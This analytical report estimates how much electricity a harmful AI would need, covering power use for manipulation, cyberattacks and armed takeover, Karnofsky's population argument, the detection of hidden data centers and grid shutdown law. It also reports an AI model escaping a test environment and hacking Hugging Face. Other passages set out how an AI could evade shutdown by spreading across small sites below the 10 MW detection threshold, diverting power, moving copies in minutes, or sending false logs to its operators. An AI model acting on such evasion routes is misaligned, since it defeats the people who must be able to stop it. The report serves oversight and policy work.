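In the slow case, chips improve by 26% a year. Zhu's index implies that prices fall 2.1-fold a year, but some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. Chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year after 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing 2.1 by 1.49 leaves a software gain of about 1.4-fold a year.

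The middle case uses a 40% gain from chips and the threefold algorithmic gain from *The Price of Progress*. The fast case uses the 2.3-fold growth in agent capacity per watt for chips. For software, it divides the 13-fold fall in prices by 2.6 to remove the effect of chips that are cheaper and better suited to agents, which leaves a factor of 5. This is generous, because part of that factor comes from shrinking profits and because the price of any given ability falls more slowly the longer that ability has existed.

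| Case | New chips only | New software only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2× | 2.7× | 5.5× |
| Middle | 2.7× | 27× | 74× |
| Fast | 12× | 125× | 1,500× |

A one-gigawatt site could initially run 25,000 copies of a model that needed 40 kilowatts per copy. After three years, it could run the equivalent of about 140,000 copies in the slow case and 1.9 million in the middle case.

To get the middle result by adding power alone, the owner would need 74 GW, more than all the world's AI data centers have today. Even very fast construction would fall short. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and three years at that pace would increase it only 12-fold.

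Someone has to make, ship and install new chips. Filling a one-gigawatt site with GB300s would take about 470,000 of them, nearly a third of all those sold by the end of 2025, and an order of that size is hard to hide. New software only has to be distributed, and a 10-gigabit connection could carry a model the size of Kimi K2.6 to another site in under seven minutes. An AI cut off from chip suppliers would therefore be limited to the gains in the software column of the table.

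That column assumes software keeps improving at past rates, which come from years when AI companies were also adding researchers and computing capacity. With a fixed electricity supply, software could improve much faster or much more slowly.

### Could AI researchers speed up software progress?

AI systems that can do AI research could improve their own algorithms. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. If progress kept accelerating this way without new hardware, the result would be a software-only intelligence explosion.

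Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the answer depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers often express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI systems do research at a rate proportional to this efficiency, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

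When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so ten doublings take about six times as long as the first. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that *r* will be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI fully automates AI research, with a median of about 1.2. It gives a 60% chance that automation would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

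The calculation of doubling times leaves out the experiments that research needs. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and power. Automated researchers would run on the same fixed supply as their experiments, so adding more researchers would leave less for testing.

### How far research labor can replace compute

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labor, companies use about σ% more labor for each unit of compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra research labor can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, but if σ is below 1, that shortage caps research output however many researchers there are.

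A standard formula gives the height of that ceiling:

research speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*C* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labor, both set to 1 today and given equal weight. If compute stays at 1 while labor grows without limit, and σ is below 1, research speed can rise to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's speed. That limit is 2 times if σ is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.83, and 512 times if it is 0.9. A small error in σ can therefore change the estimated limit from a modest speedup to an enormous one.

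Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company buys the mix of labor and compute that produces the most research for its money, and looked at how the mix changed with wages and the price of compute. Their main model gave σ of about 2.6, so labor could readily replace compute. A second model gave about −0.1, in effect zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

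The two results differ because the models measure compute differently. The first uses the total compute available for research. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those AI models have grown so quickly that even a large increase in compute allows few such experiments. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is a reason to think small experiments are sometimes not enough.

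Davidson (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, doubts that estimates from ordinary conditions apply when labor becomes far more abundant. AI researchers might also be smarter than human ones, so they could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from each result. A formula that only counts researchers leaves this out. But there is no direct evidence about these extreme conditions. Four companies over one decade provide little data, and none of them multiplied its research labor while its compute stayed the same.

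Evidence from 2026 may be more informative. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, far faster than the supply of compute has grown. If AI progress speeds up more than the extra compute can explain, the case for easy substitution will be stronger. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in November, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point.

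Even if σ is close to zero, fixing a site's power wouldn't keep its compute for experiments from growing. A site that kept replacing its chips could do 26% to 40% more arithmetic each year on the same electricity, and better software would let it run more experiments of a given size. To freeze its compute, someone would have to cut off its supply of new chips as well as cap its power.

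## Whether harmful plans could run on today's power supply

A harmful plan needs data center electricity to run the AI's chips, and more energy to carry out the plan's physical steps, such as running a laboratory or driving a convoy of trucks. The AI often doesn't have to supply that additional energy, because existing machines already have their own fuel or grid connection, and people get their energy from food. If an AI persuaded a general to move an army, the data center would only have to power the conversation, because the army would burn its own diesel.

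### Four kinds of plan

Manipulation takes very little electricity. According to Epoch AI, a chatbot query uses less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds, or less than 2.8 watt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025, which would have taken less than half a gigawatt in total. Sending ten messages a day to everyone in the United States would take slightly less. An AI that wanted political influence could concentrate on far fewer people. If it assigned a full-time agent to each of 10,000 officials, executives and journalists, and each agent drew 3.4 kilowatts, the middle estimate for the Navier–Stokes agents, the total would be 34 megawatts. The AI could use existing phones and social networks to reach people who already have the authority to sign orders. The plan could fail because people don't believe the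 AI, but not because it lacked electricity.

A cyberattack does its damage through the victim's machines, using the victim's electricity. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which an open AI model built working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. If all of that money had gone to renting GB200 chips at $4 an hour, the chips would have used about 470 kilowatt-hours per attack, as much as an average American household uses in 16 days. Attacks on well-defended systems would cost more, but OpenAI's 1.9 GW could supply the electricity to build 10,000 of the browser attacks in two and a half hours. An AI that attacked the power grid would risk cutting power to its own chips.

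A biological attack would depend on existing laboratories, suppliers and skilled workers, whether or not they knew what they were helping with. Even a large laboratory building draws perhaps a megawatt, about a thousandth of what the biggest AI data centers draw, and a disease that spreads from person to person needs no electricity. The attack would be limited by access to materials, practical skill and the time laboratory work takes.

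An armed takeover with human help could use forces that already have weapons, vehicles and fuel. Robots would need charging, but not much by the standards of a national grid. If each robot averaged one kilowatt, a force of two million, roughly the size of the US armed forces including reserves, would draw 2 GW, or less than 0.1% of the world's electricity. Making the robots would be much harder. Existing factories could switch to producing them, but a plan that needed many more robots than those factories could make would be delayed until new factories, and perhaps new power plants to run them, were built.

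*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that contains a well-known story of an AI takeover. The book's fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels only later, after it has made itself much smarter and invented microscopic factories that copy themselves.

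### Karnofsky's population argument

In 2022 the blogger and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year.

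The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies on each chip. They would also need somewhere to run that people couldn't easily shut down. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them, or hide their activity on a company's servers by appearing to still work for the company. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

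Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for ten of Karnofsky's AIs. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it is now close to 50 million. An estimate based on power use is similar. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 45 to 60 GW that the world's AI chips can now draw would power 40 to 54 million.

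A training run of 10³⁰ operations would take every AI chip in the world about eight months at full speed. Real training runs are much smaller. The 0.31 TWh used to train Grok 4 could have powered at most 10²⁷ operations, enough to run 300,000 of the AI copies Karnofsky describes for a year.

A harmful AI wouldn't be limited to the chips it was trained on. Fifty million H100-equivalents could run 500 million copies if the chips always worked at full speed, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models do 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they are capable of, which would allow 25 to 150 million copies.

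A different method gives a similar range. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from forecasts of how much high-speed memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because memory supply limits AI chip production. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run and got 33 to 171 million of today's best agents running at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Since agents work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Some of these chips don't exist yet, and delays in building data centers could keep others idle.

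Estimates for a single company vary even more. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. When Epoch divided OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, it got about 100,000. Karnofsky's estimate of 10¹⁴ would give about 1 million.

None of these counts shows that the agents can do what Karnofsky assumed, and today's models still fail at some jobs that a person could do from a computer. In a July 2026 report summarized by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress by millions of virtual researchers may be capped by how well they can divide up a problem and combine the results. Human organizations have the same difficulty, so it weakens the comparison between AIs and people less than it weakens forecasts that multiply output by the number of copies.

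### The 100-terawatt objection

Another argument that energy would limit a harmful superintelligent AI assumes that the AI must outthink all of humanity, which takes the equivalent of 10 billion human minds. If each mind needs about ten graphics processors drawing 10 kilowatts in total, the AI would need 100 terawatts of power, about 28 times the world's average electricity generation of 3.6 terawatts. It would also need 100 billion processors, roughly 2,000 times as many as the world now has.

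The arithmetic is right, and 10 kilowatts per mind is a reasonable guess, about three times the middle estimate for a Navier–Stokes agent. The number of minds is much harder to defend and affects the result far more.

| Human-equivalent minds | At 40 W each | At 3.4 kW each | At 10 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2 MW | 17 MW | 50 MW |
| 1 million | 40 MW | 3.4 GW | 10 GW |
| 10 million | 0.4 GW | 34 GW | 100 GW |
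| 300 million | 12 GW | 1,000 GW | 3,000 GW |
| 10 billion | 400 GW | 34,000 GW | 100,000 GW |

The 40-watt column is based on the power drawn by a Kimi K2.6 stream with medium-length inputs. At 10 kilowatts per mind, the world's AI data centers could run about 4.5 to 6 million minds, so the objection holds only if a takeover needs more than that.

Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need 3,000 GW at 10 kilowatts each, more than 80% of the world's electricity. They fit on present hardware only because Karnofsky assumed that each copy needs much less computation than a 10-kilowatt copy would. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, with the chips running at full speed, each copy would use about 110 watts and all of them together about 35 GW. If Karnofsky's population and the 10-kilowatt figure are both right, the AI would need far more power than it could get today.

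A takeover might not need that many minds. Most of the world's eight billion people are busy with work like farming, teaching and driving, and wouldn't be thinking about how to stop an AI. Far fewer have the right skills and access. The leading AI companies, for example, employ around 10,000 people in total, according to Epoch AI. Running one AI mind for each of those employees, at 10 kilowatts per mind, would take 100 megawatts.

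A figure of 10 billion might make sense for a task like redoing most of the thinking behind the modern chip industry to invent a better kind of computer. But an AI could take control of a government without doing that.

Some people think a few thousand human-level minds could be enough to carry out a harmful plan, since individual dictators have taken over large countries. At 10 kilowatts per mind, 5,000 minds would need 50 megawatts, about 4% of the IT power at Colossus 2. The small number would matter less if the minds were also faster than people, never slept and shared everything they learned.

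The comparison with dictators, however, leaves out the police, soldiers and officials who help them and do a great deal of thinking of their own. A few thousand AI minds would likewise need people or machines to carry out their orders, so a low estimate of the electricity required usually assumes a lot of human cooperation. Human minds may also be the wrong unit for measuring a superintelligent AI, since a large number of average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would find.

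### Taking electricity from other users

An AI that needed more power could get it from other users without building a power plant. If it controlled a government or had officials acting for it, that government could ration electricity and give data centers priority. A company under its influence could buy power that other users would otherwise have bought.

The easiest gains come from chips that already have power. AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, so running them at full capacity would raise their power use by a factor of 1.25 to 1.7. Taking over other companies' chips would add much more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of the roughly 30 GW worldwide, so an AI that spread from OpenAI's data centers to all the others would have had about 16 times as much power.

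Relatively few institutions control those chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those five companies, or the US government, could therefore redirect most of the world's AI compute.

Beyond the existing AI data centers, the possible gains are larger but harder to use.

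| If AI received all the electricity from | Power available | Multiple of present AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, at peak | 132 GW | 2 to 3 |
| A tenth of world generation | 360 GW | 6 to 8 |
| All US generation | 500 GW | 8 to 11 |
| All world generation | 3,600 GW | 60 to 80 |

All the world's electricity would support only 360 million minds at 10 kilowatts each. That is enough for Karnofsky's population, but it is less than 4% of the 10 billion in the 100-terawatt objection. A plan that needed 10 billion such minds would have to wait for better chips, better software or an enormous amount of construction.

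The AI would also run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity to divert. At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 360 GW would power more than 300 million H100-equivalents, at least six times the present stock. The grid is another limit, because a data center's substation can carry a limited amount of current, and electricity saved in one region may have no route to a data center in another.

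An AI could divert much of the electricity it needs from other users by buying it. Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the computing capacity shipped through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, all the electricity the world generates in a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. Li and Bye warn that customers may not want that much AI work, and electricity prices would rise if one buyer tried to buy a large share of the supply. Still, an AI working through a rich company could outbid many other users while appearing to run an ordinary business.

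Seizing electricity by force would be far more conspicuous. World electricity use is growing by about 1,000 TWh this year, an average of around 115 GW. A tenth of world generation equals three years of growth at that rate, so an AI that took that much at once would leave homes and factories without power.

### Experiments and human cooperation

A harmful AI might move slowly even with all the electricity it could use. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that new physical technology requires experiments, and that being smarter doesn't make a given experiment run faster. If a weapon took 50 week-long experiments in sequence, developing it would take almost a year. An AI may also have to wait for permission, for example if a company requires two people to approve an important action.

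Luuk tested the idea in a simulation. An agent tries one hypothesis at a time, and its intelligence β is the probability that it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses that lead anywhere. Its chance of success on each try is:

β + (1 − β)*r*

If *r* is 10%, an agent with β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As *r* approaches zero, this advantage rises toward a limit of 9 times. Luuk also compared a digital setting with a physical one in which each test took 100 times as long. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. When Luuk required authorization for some steps in the digital setting, the smarter agent's advantage fell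 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

These limits depend heavily on how Luuk defines intelligence in the simulation. A smart agent chooses better tests, but it can't run several at once, invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. The ceiling of 9 also depends on Luuk's choice of a β of 0.1 for an ordinary agent. Compared with Luuk's least intelligent agent, which has a β of 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems.

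Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the assumption that the time per experiment is fixed. According to Kraus, they expect a superintelligent AI to replace many experiments with computer simulations and to learn much more from existing data. It could design its technology with enough margin for error to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make something like self-replicating microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

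Many harmful plans wouldn't need new physical technology. Luuk accepts that an AI could move fast if it needed only digital actions, or if a dangerous system already existed and only a weak barrier kept the AI from using it. Manipulation, cyberattacks and a takeover using existing armed forces could all meet one of these conditions. A biological attack is more likely to involve slow laboratory work.

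When experiments do limit how fast a plan can proceed, electricity matters less. More power wouldn't make a week-long experiment finish sooner, and a shortage wouldn't delay it much as long as the laboratory stayed open. Luuk's argument is a good reason to expect some plans to take months or years, but it gives no reason to think building power plants would cause the delay.

People could also refuse to cooperate. Kraus points out that a superintelligent AI might face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, many of them opposed to any single system taking over. The AI's share of the world's computing would then matter more than its total power supply. With OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, it would have had about 6% of the power available to AI, and its opponents could have used the rest.

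Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that other AI systems wouldn't provide a balance of power if they worked together toward shared goals that conflicted with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other systems to side with each other, because people won't know how to control any of them well enough. Kraus thinks this is too pessimistic, since imperfect control might still be enough to prevent widespread collusion. If Kraus is right, a harmful AI would have to hide from other AI systems as well as people while it waited for experiments to finish or tried to win more allies.

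## Finding an AI by its power use and cutting it off

Anyone trying to stop a harmful AI by cutting its electricity first has to know where its chips are. The biggest sites are easy to spot because a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a substation, a contract with a utility and a lot of equipment to remove the heat that nearly all of its electricity turns into. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has 237 MW of IT power.

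### The 10-megawatt threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could find smaller, undeclared data centers under a possible international agreement to restrict AI. It concludes that satellites can reliably detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

Seen from above, sites of different power differ mostly in their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site might fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so cooling towers beside such a small building look unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits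 in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive features from above.

The evidence for the threshold is thin and comes mainly from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But they don't think searchers could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

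Electricity records are a second way to search. A data center's average hourly demand stays fairly level day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would certainly notice a steady 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. The records are therefore most useful alongside images, for example when an ordinary-looking warehouse draws as much power as a factory. They also don't cover sites that generate their own electricity.

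Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests looking for discrepancies in national statistics. Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to check whether the growth figures were exaggerated. Discrepancies of this kind could reveal only a very large AI program, since one drawing 10 MW would use about 0.002% of average US generation.

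Quite a lot of AI could run below the threshold. If each agent uses 3.4 kW, the middle estimate for the Navier–Stokes agents, 10 MW would power about 2,900 agents. If chips and software improve as in the middle case for a fixed power supply, in three years a 10 MW site could do work that takes 740 MW today.

Finding a data center also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Treaty inspectors would be looking for unknown buildings, but a harmful AI might be running in a well-known one, where its electricity use could look exactly like that of paying customers.

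### How a disconnection works

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) treats cutting the grid connection as the last of six responses to an AI that has escaped its operators' control, because it is the least precise and the most costly. After noticing the problem, the developer or cloud provider would try to revoke the AI's passwords and network access, and the developer would try to shut down the model. If copies were running on machines the developer didn't control, the data center's operator could shut down the facility. If the operator refused, the authorities could try to make network companies disconnect the site, but the AI would stay online if they missed a single data link.

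If someone with authority orders the power cut, the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, tells the utility that owns the local lines to carry out the order. An employee in the utility's control room then opens circuit breakers at the substation, usually by remote control. The breakers take a fraction of a second to open.

If a data center's grid power were cut, its chips would probably keep running. Batteries take over immediately and typically last several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Many data centers store enough fuel for one to three days. A generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, so a one-gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would burn 6 million liters a day, about 180 tanker trucks' worth. Stopping the deliveries would shut the site down within days. Some AI sites have backup for only part of their load, so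 many of their chips would shut down much sooner. A site with its own gas turbines could run as long as gas arrived through the pipeline.

To stop the chips quickly, someone has to shut off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply. The data center's staff can shut off all three from inside the building, so their cooperation is more useful than the utility's.

Data centers already switch to backup power automatically. In 2026, they cut their demand on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, by 3 GW within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

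Grid operators worry about sudden drops in demand because they leave too much generation on the system. In July, Texas approved rules on how data centers must ride through disturbances in voltage and frequency (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). Disconnecting several gigawatts of AI at once would cause the same kind of disturbance, so a utility would probably have to do it in stages.

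### Powers for grid emergencies

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power at short notice. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court. Officials do have the authority to cut off data centers during electricity shortages, and Texas has gone furthest in writing that authority into law.

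The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6) took effect in June 2025. It applies to the area run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state. Four of its provisions deal with curtailment, an ordered or agreed cut in the electricity a user draws.

| Users covered | What the law provides for |
|---|---|
| New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | In an energy emergency, ERCOT can have the utility order them to run their generators or cut their demand |
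| Most users connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | The utility must have the equipment to curtail them when it is imposing outages to save the grid |
| Sites of at least 75 MW that volunteer | ERCOT pays them to cut demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
| New sites above 75 MW that share a connection with an existing power plant | The state can require them to cut demand during certain events |

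The first provision lets a site comply by starting its own generators, which keep its computers running. This makes sense in a shortage, when the aim is to free up electricity for other people, but it would not shut down a dangerous AI.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas turned the last provision into a stricter rule, *16 TAC §25.205*. Data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant must be able to stop drawing from the grid within 30 minutes, without compensation. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the first case to test the law, decided by the commission on July 24, 2026. It concerned a 260 MW AI data center that Google is helping to develop beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. A neighboring data center already shared the wind farm's connection, and ERCOT wanted to be able to disconnect both data centers, a total of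 525.5 MW, in an emergency.

The companies called this double-counting because the cut would be twice the wind farm's capacity. The commission sided with ERCOT because if only one data center disconnected, the other would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. The companies also argued that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that the companies had accepted that risk in return for a faster connection. But the wider site will also have 933 MW of gas turbines with no grid connection, which an order to leave the grid wouldn't stop. Sites with no grid connection at all generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to the American Public Power Association, though they may have to register with the commission.

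Texas is still working out how to apply SB 6. On September 18 the Public Utility Commission adopted connection standards for large users that were softer than its March proposal (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. Governor Greg Abbott had already ordered an audit of data center applications in August, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection studies until the audit was finished.

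None of these rules gives ERCOT the power to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing. The curtailment equipment that SB 6 requires could physically cut off an AI's grid supply, but the law allows its use only to protect the grid.

### Proposed powers to stop a dangerous AI

In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

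Developers would be responsible for keeping a working switch, which doesn't help much if the AI is running on someone else's machines. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

The British government has rejected a new last-resort shutdown power. In September the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*.

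### The case for electricity as a lever

Some people think governments should make more use of electricity to control AI, because a large site can't move, is hard to hide and needs a utility's permission to connect. Before a site is connected, the government could ask who owns it, what its computers will do and how staff would shut it down, and refuse the connection if the answers are unsatisfactory.

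Governments already collect some information about large power users for other reasons. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that Texas is asking each project about its owners, funding and power source, and that those that don't answer could lose access to the grid. SB 6 also requires new large users to tell their utility about their backup generators. In Canada, Hydro-Québec charges a separate electricity rate to customers who mine cryptocurrency, so it has to know what some of its customers' computers are for. Adding a question about advanced AI would require little extra paperwork.

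Physical controls may also keep working when software fails. If an AI had taken over a data center's monitoring system, a technician could still cut its power by opening a breaker by hand. To prevent this, the AI would have to deceive or recruit people at the site before acting openly, which would take time and might expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort for a monitored site, because the operator can cut power to every chip from one place.

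But the technician needs a reason to open the breaker. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a building. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile it sends the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the adapted version.

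Even after someone noticed, the people in charge might not act. The developer might fear losing business or being sued, and officials might disagree about whether the AI was out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures could easily occur together, because a capable AI would try to cause them by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people who might stop it.

A false alarm would also be expensive. One gigawatt runs about 530,000 GB200 chips, which would rent for around $50 million a day at the earlier figure of $4 per chip-hour. Customers would lose the services that depended on those chips, and in a shared building, companies with no connection to the AI would lose service too. These losses would be tiny compared with those from a mass-casualty attack, so most people would accept them if the evidence were clear. Colgan and colleagues note that officials might also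 quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an obvious emergency. Cost and legal obstacles are most likely to delay a shutdown when the danger is uncertain, which is also when acting early could do the most good.

The shutdown also has to happen before the AI can move to another site. A model like Kimi K2.6 can do that in minutes over a fast connection, while the Texas rule gives a data center 30 minutes to disconnect from the grid. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can restart elsewhere before people find it and issue a shutdown order.

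### One site or ten thousand

An AI that runs in many places at once is much harder to cut off, even if its total power use is the same. Suppose it uses one gigawatt, and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding and shutting down each site, independently of the others.

| Number of sites | Power per site | Data centers at least that large, worldwide | Chance of stopping every site |
|---|---|---|---|
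| 1 | 1 GW | A handful | 99% |
| 100 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Practically zero |

The ranges for the smaller sites come from a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and there are more data centers now. At 100 kilowatts, searchers would also have to consider millions of shops, cold stores and other businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

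If the authorities had a 99% chance of finding each of 10,000 sites, they would miss 100 on average, leaving the AI with 10 MW, enough for about 2,900 agents at 3.4 kilowatts each. That would still be a large success, since the AI would have lost 99% of its computing. But a 99% chance is far too optimistic for sites this small. If the authorities found only half of the sites in the 1 MW case, the AI would keep 500 MW, enough for about 147,000 agents.

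Enough AI chips are untraced for this to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public information leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, so a million would draw about 1.3 GW. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that haven't published what they own.

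Spreading across many small sites has drawbacks for the AI. A 100-kilowatt site can power about 50 GB200 chips, and Kimi K2.6 needs only three, so separate copies could easily run there. Training a large model across thousands of sites would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Each site would also need equipment, a building and someone to make repairs, so more people could notice the operation.

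Keeping chips from reaching unknown sites may be easier than searching for them afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new AI chips from the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors and only three companies make the high-speed memory. If every new chip went to a known site, inspectors would need to search only for chips that were already hidden.

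## How long the power would last without people

The grid would soon fail if the people who run it stopped working, so nobody would have to cut off an AI's electricity. How long the AI had to find another supply would depend on the kind of power plant and on how much of the work machines could do.

### The work of running a grid

About 43,700 Americans worked as power plant operators or grid dispatchers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. If each works 40 hours a week, around 10,000 are on duty at any moment. Plant operators respond to alarms, start and stop generators, and adjust their output as demand changes. Dispatchers open and close circuit breakers to route current around damaged lines, so that one failure doesn't spread. Many more people mine coal, maintain gas wells and pipelines, refuel reactors and replace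 broken parts.

Power plants often break down even when fully staffed. Breakdowns kept 9.2% of conventional plant capacity out of service in 2025, according to North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) figures reported by Utility Dive. Montalbano writes in *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado* that the rate for coal plants was 14.1%.

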